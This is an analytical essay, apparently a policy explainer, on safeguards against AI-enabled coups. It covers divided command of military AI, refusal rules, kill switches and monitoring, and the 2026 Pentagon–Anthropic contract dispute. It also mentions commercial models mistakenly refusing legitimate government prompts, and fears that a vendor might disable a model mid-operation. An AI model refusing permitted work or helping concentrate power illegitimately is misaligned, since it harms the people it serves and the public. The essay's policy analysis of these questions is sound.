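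Other researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts. *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, which used a global sample from 1961 to 2000, found that it did. A coup researcher who reviewed De Bruin's book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo was unimpressed by counterbalancing's power to prevent coups, partly because of his own earlier work. The evidence that divided forces help defeat a coup is better than the evidence that they deter attempts.

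Coup attempts don't often turn into civil wars, but De Bruin found that an armed counterweight makes this more likely. The Dominican Republic had a bloodless coup in 1963, but another coup attempt in 1965 became a civil war. Machines might add to this risk, because a commander who would lose robots instead of soldiers has less reason to avoid a fight.

De Bruin's results are also limited because the book covers traditional military coups, not self-coups, and the countries in it have weaker norms against coups than the United States has. Most of the forces it describes were built to protect a ruler from the generals. Matthews (2025), in *If You’ll Be My Bodyguard*, studied coups from 1950 to 2017 and found that plotters were more likely to succeed if they captured the leader, and less likely to capture a leader who had a presidential guard. A president planning an executive coup would want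 such a guard. Dividing control of military AI systems therefore protects a country from its president only if some of the systems answer to people the president can't command.

### What it costs in battle

The usual military objection to dividing command is that it loses wars. Armies value unity of command, the principle that everyone working towards one objective should answer to one commander, because two commanders can issue contradictory orders and a committee may fail to issue any. Research on coup-proofing, or measures to keep an army from seizing power, gives this objection some support.

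*Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* (Pilster and Böhmelt, 2011) argues that coup-proofing harms soldiers' leadership and initiative and makes it harder to coordinate different units. It finds that the more a country coup-proofed relative to its opponent, the worse its forces fought. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* (Narang and Talmadge, 2018) finds that states that coup-proofed, or whose armies had a significant role in internal affairs, were substantially less likely to win wars against other states, even after controlling for regime type and material strength. *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force* (Powell, 2014) points out that the obstacles that make it hard for units to coordinate a coup also make it hard for them to coordinate in combat, and that rival forces take resources from the regular army.

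It isn't clear how much of this damage Forethought's designs would cause, because some of the most harmful coup-proofing measures have nothing to do with distributing control. *Recouping after Coup-Proofing* lists duplicate institutions, severe limits on communication between branches, and promotion for loyalty instead of merit. Neither small-unit command nor joint approval requires a country to promote officers for loyalty or limit communication between units. Machines under fifty different officers could still share everything their sensors detect. Using several suppliers does involve duplication, though, and their systems would have to work together.

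Dividing command would still have a drawback, mainly that it slows the force down. Under small-unit command, fifty people have to pass on an order before a thousand machines can act on it. Joint approval can be faster if the officials agree on an aim in advance and let the machines pursue it without asking again. A force defending a border could then respond to an attack in seconds, and would have to wait for new approval only if someone wanted to use it for something else.

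A country that accepts weaker forces may also compensate in ways that create other risks. According to *Recouping after Coup-Proofing*, leaders who have weakened their armies this way turn to alliances, or to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, when they face an external threat.

### Nuclear launch as a precedent

The United States already divides control of its nuclear weapons, but only among the officers who carry out a launch order. Two officers in a missile launch centre must act together to launch, so neither can start a war alone. Only the president can give that order. Advisers may object, and officers may refuse an order they judge illegal, but neither the defence secretary nor Congress has a formal veto.

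The precedent shows that an army can accept a two-person rule even for a weapon it might have to fire within minutes. The second officer protects the country from a rogue colleague, but if both officers follow procedure, neither protects it from the president, who is the main danger in an executive coup. Military AI built on this pattern would need two people to carry out an order to surround the legislature, but the president alone could still give that order.

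The main argument for leaving the nuclear decision to one person is that a president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, and a committee might not assemble in time. That argument hardly applies to sending a thousand robots into the capital.

Joint approval could also fail if an attack killed three of the five officials, leaving nobody able to redirect the force. Each official would therefore need a deputy appointed before the emergency, because a president who could appoint deputies during it could choose three who would agree.

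## What the US government and AI companies did in 2026

Both of Forethought's rules depend on a government accepting limits on its weapons and leaving those limits in place. In early 2026, the Pentagon rejected two limits that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had written into its terms for military customers. Forethought had not proposed either limit, but the dispute gives some idea of what happens when a government wants to remove a safeguard.

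### Two limits and an ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models made for national security customers. Anthropic's terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits caused no concern for a long time, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). While both were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and then an agreement worth up to $200 million.

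In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The company had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage or spy on military systems. Or the department might use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

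Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, giving departments that relied on it six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal to supply the Pentagon. It reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a staff memo that later leaked.

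Some negotiation continued after the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally signed it, Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the case for it, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's argument is about democratic authority. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations, and said that the commander-in-chief and the American people should decide the fate of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael also worried that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. He said Anthropic had proposed that the department phone it in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. A commander could fairly object to having to do this during an attack.

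In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) agreed that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He didn't oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, and thought they might be critical to national defence. His main objection was that current AI wasn't reliable enough to run them. He also argued that, without proper oversight, these weapons couldn't be trusted to show the judgment that professional troops show every day. This concern is close to Forethought's worry about coups.

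Amodei's complaint about surveillance was that the law is out of date. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a detailed picture of anyone's life, so a promise to use AI only lawfully gives little protection against such surveillance.

Law-following AI could in principle satisfy a contract for all lawful uses, since it would refuse only unlawful ones. But if it refused an order that Pentagon lawyers had approved, the Pentagon would have much the same complaint about the model as it had about Anthropic's terms.

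The two limits were also weaker than one might assume from the argument over them, because they existed only in writing. Anthropic couldn't see what the department typed into Claude Gov, and couldn't alter the model or shut it down after delivery. A monitoring tool scored prompts for risk, but it couldn't intervene and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. If the department had broken its promise, the company might never have found out. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a 2026 follow-up to its report on coups, notes that government contracts often forbid companies to retain any data, which makes it hard for them to police how officials use AI.

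### A constitution for some models

Training can constrain a model even when its developer can't watch it. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude under which the model should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. The constitution compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation power grabs have historically needed. Its rule is close to Forethought's refusal rule but broader in one respect, because it also covers illegitimate ways of concentrating power that don't break the law.

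However, the constitution covers Claude models on general release, and Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit it. Claude Gov is a separate set of models, so readers can't tell from the constitution how it would respond to an order to close a legislature. The court says that Claude Gov keeps some of the commercial models' protections, but doesn't list them all.

One ordinary reason to make special models for government is that commercial models sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. Military customers will complain about mistaken refusals too, and a developer that loosens a model to reduce them could easily weaken its refusals to help with a coup.

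### Two courts disagree

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, so the company brought two cases. In San Francisco on 27 August, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process, and that the company didn't meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo, and government lawyers had backed away from its main claim, that Anthropic had backdoor access to its models. Lin doubted that officials really feared sabotage, since they had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days earlier and were still discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, a newer model. But she accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier.

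But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

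On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by 20 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Washington ruling could matter a good deal for the refusal rule. Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing certain national security work. Forethought wants developers to build refusals into their models. The judges were considering work that the department believed its contract allowed, so their reasoning doesn't count against a model that refuses a plainly criminal order, but it does give the executive wide discretion to treat disputed refusals as a security risk.

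### Would leaders just remove the safeguards?

One objection to Forethought's rules is that any leader powerful enough to attempt a coup could first remove the safeguards from military AI. *AI-Enabled Coups* replied that a government can't unilaterally change a company's terms of service, that coalitions can defend the rules, and that many potential coup leaders are opportunists who would exploit a gap in the safeguards but wouldn't spend years creating one.

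The claim about terms of service turned out to be true but not very reassuring. The Pentagon couldn't rewrite Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic refused to change them, so the Pentagon punished Anthropic and turned to other companies. It never carried out its threat to use the Defense Production Act, so nobody knows whether that would have worked.

The episode also shows a drawback of Forethought's advice to buy from several suppliers, since a government can then drop whichever one refuses. Hegseth made this point when he told Anthropic how many other vendors he had. A company that adopts a safeguard alone can lose its contract, leaving the army without the safeguard. The safeguard would have to bind every supplier, which probably requires a statute.

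The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs supporting Anthropic from 149 former judges, former service secretaries and retired senior officers, civil liberties groups, industry associations, and employees of OpenAI and Google writing in a personal capacity. One brief supported the government. A defence bill before Congress in July would have stopped the government from labelling a domestic company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), an online account of the hearing.

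But this coalition was mostly defending a company's right to refuse without being ruined. Even a complete victory in court would not restore the two limits to the Pentagon's contracts. Forethought now suggests organising AI researchers to draw red lines around certain uses and enforce them with boycotts. To avoid antitrust trouble, each researcher would pledge individually. This would pressure all the leading companies at once if enough researchers were willing to risk their jobs.

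The dispute can't test the claim about opportunists, because there is no sign that anyone at the Pentagon wanted the limits removed in order to stage a coup. Officials wanted freedom to use what they had bought. This is still worrying, because if officials remove safeguards for ordinary bureaucratic and military reasons, an opportunist ten years later may not need to remove them.

### NSPM-11 and the weapons directive

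On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that turned much of the Pentagon's position into general policy. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system the military depends on. Companies also may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, though they can grant waivers of up to a year.

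Parts of the memorandum would help against coups. A company head who can secretly change or switch off the army's AI is dangerous, and the memorandum forbids that arrangement. It also criticizes earlier administrations for relying on single vendors, and gives agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures to bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. It bans unlawful surveillance. Its ban on off-switches covers only companies and adversaries, so a public body such as a parliament could in theory still hold one.

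The memorandum requires AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable law. It also orders a new version of the Pentagon's weapons directive to ensure that AI systems "respect the chain of command". It doesn't specify which requirement takes precedence if the two conflict, a gap also present in the training of Forethought's hypothetical military robots. The definitions describe the chain of command as a means of accomplishing "a lawful objective", which could be read as excluding illegal orders. But the memorandum doesn't specify who decides whether an objective is lawful, or require AI systems to refuse illegal orders.

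Under the Pentagon's approach, commanders and heads of agencies remain accountable for keeping the use of AI within the Constitution and the privacy laws. O'Keefe and his co-authors would add legal duties for the AI itself. The Pentagon's approach works better in ordinary cases, when a court can punish the commander, than against a coup. A general who expects a coup to succeed has little reason to fear a court martial, because there probably won't be one if it does.

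In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy advocacy group EPIC accuses the administration of supporting civil liberties in words only. The memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court, and some of the policy was to go into a classified annex.

The president ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems since 2012. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban fully autonomous weapons or limit how many of them one person may command. The rewrite was due by 3 September 2026 but doesn't appear to have been made public by early December.

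People still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). A limit on how much autonomous force an officer commands would be easy to evade if it were unclear which weapons counted towards it.

Hegseth has proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command at the Pentagon, and two months later an internal memo set near-term deadlines for firming up the plan (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command would put autonomous weapons under one headquarters, but control could stay divided if it trains units and hands them over to other commanders. If it also directs them in operations, its head would be an obvious person for a plotter to recruit, or for a president planning an executive coup to appoint.

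### Rules in a statute

A president or defence secretary can rewrite a directive at any time. Congress could make the rules harder to remove by putting them in law. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved provisions for the 2027 defence authorization act, the annual bill that sets military policy (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). The provisions cover human judgment over the use of force, people's ability to intervene, record-keeping, and nuclear launch. They have no legal force until both chambers agree on a text and it becomes law.

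These subjects overlap only partly with Forethought's concerns. Human judgment is a good safeguard against a machine that picks the wrong target, but in a coup the person exercising that judgment may be the plotter. The power to intervene is a similarly weak safeguard if only the commander who gave the order has it. Records are more promising because they could reveal months of suspicious preparation, as long as someone outside the chain of command reads them in time.

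Forethought sees the annual defence and intelligence bills as the best opportunity to legislate safeguards, because Congress has to pass them every year and adding provisions to them is easier. Its 2026 proposals turn the earlier principles into requirements that could be written into law. They include a limit on how much autonomous force any one person can command, multi-party authorization (a form of joint approval), and geofencing, which would make a weapon stop working inside a set area, such as the capital.

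Geofencing, like the proposed ban on firing on citizens inside the country, doesn't require the machine to reason about the law. But someone must be able to lift the restriction if an enemy invades, and a president staging a coup would try to use that exception. Lifting it should therefore require approval from several people, including at least one whom the president can't dismiss.

A cap on how many armed robots each officer controls has to cover software as well as weapons. Forethought points out that no specific rules govern general-purpose AI in the military, though such systems could eventually command whole battalions. Suppose the law allows each officer 20 armed robots, but one general controls the planning system that directs them all. That general would control all the robots even though no officer had exceeded the limit.

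The follow-up also proposes comprehensive logs of the government's AI use, which would count as federal records. Software would flag suspicious behaviour to an outside body, perhaps a congressional committee or a court like the one that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. This could catch slow preparations for a coup, but a committee would not meet in time to stop a sudden one.

Forethought still wants law-following AI in government, but acknowledges that basic questions about it remain open. As a fallback, it suggests a narrower duty not to help undermine the constitutional order, though it says even this would be hard to assess. It also acknowledges that some of its proposed rules may slow adoption, and prefers those that add protection without giving up much military capability.

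| Forethought's 2025 rule | Company policy | Executive policy | Draft law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI refuses illegal orders | Anthropic's constitution has Claude refuse to help with illegitimate power grabs, but covers general-release models. Its military terms banned two uses, legal or not. | NSPM-11 requires AI to operate lawfully and to respect the chain of command, without ranking the two. | The Senate committee's provisions rely on human judgment and intervention. |
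| No individual commands enough military AI for a coup | Anthropic's two limits didn't address how much force one person commands. | NSPM-11 sets no cap and protects the existing chain of command, with the president at the top. | Human judgment and records may expose misuse, but don't cap anyone's force. |
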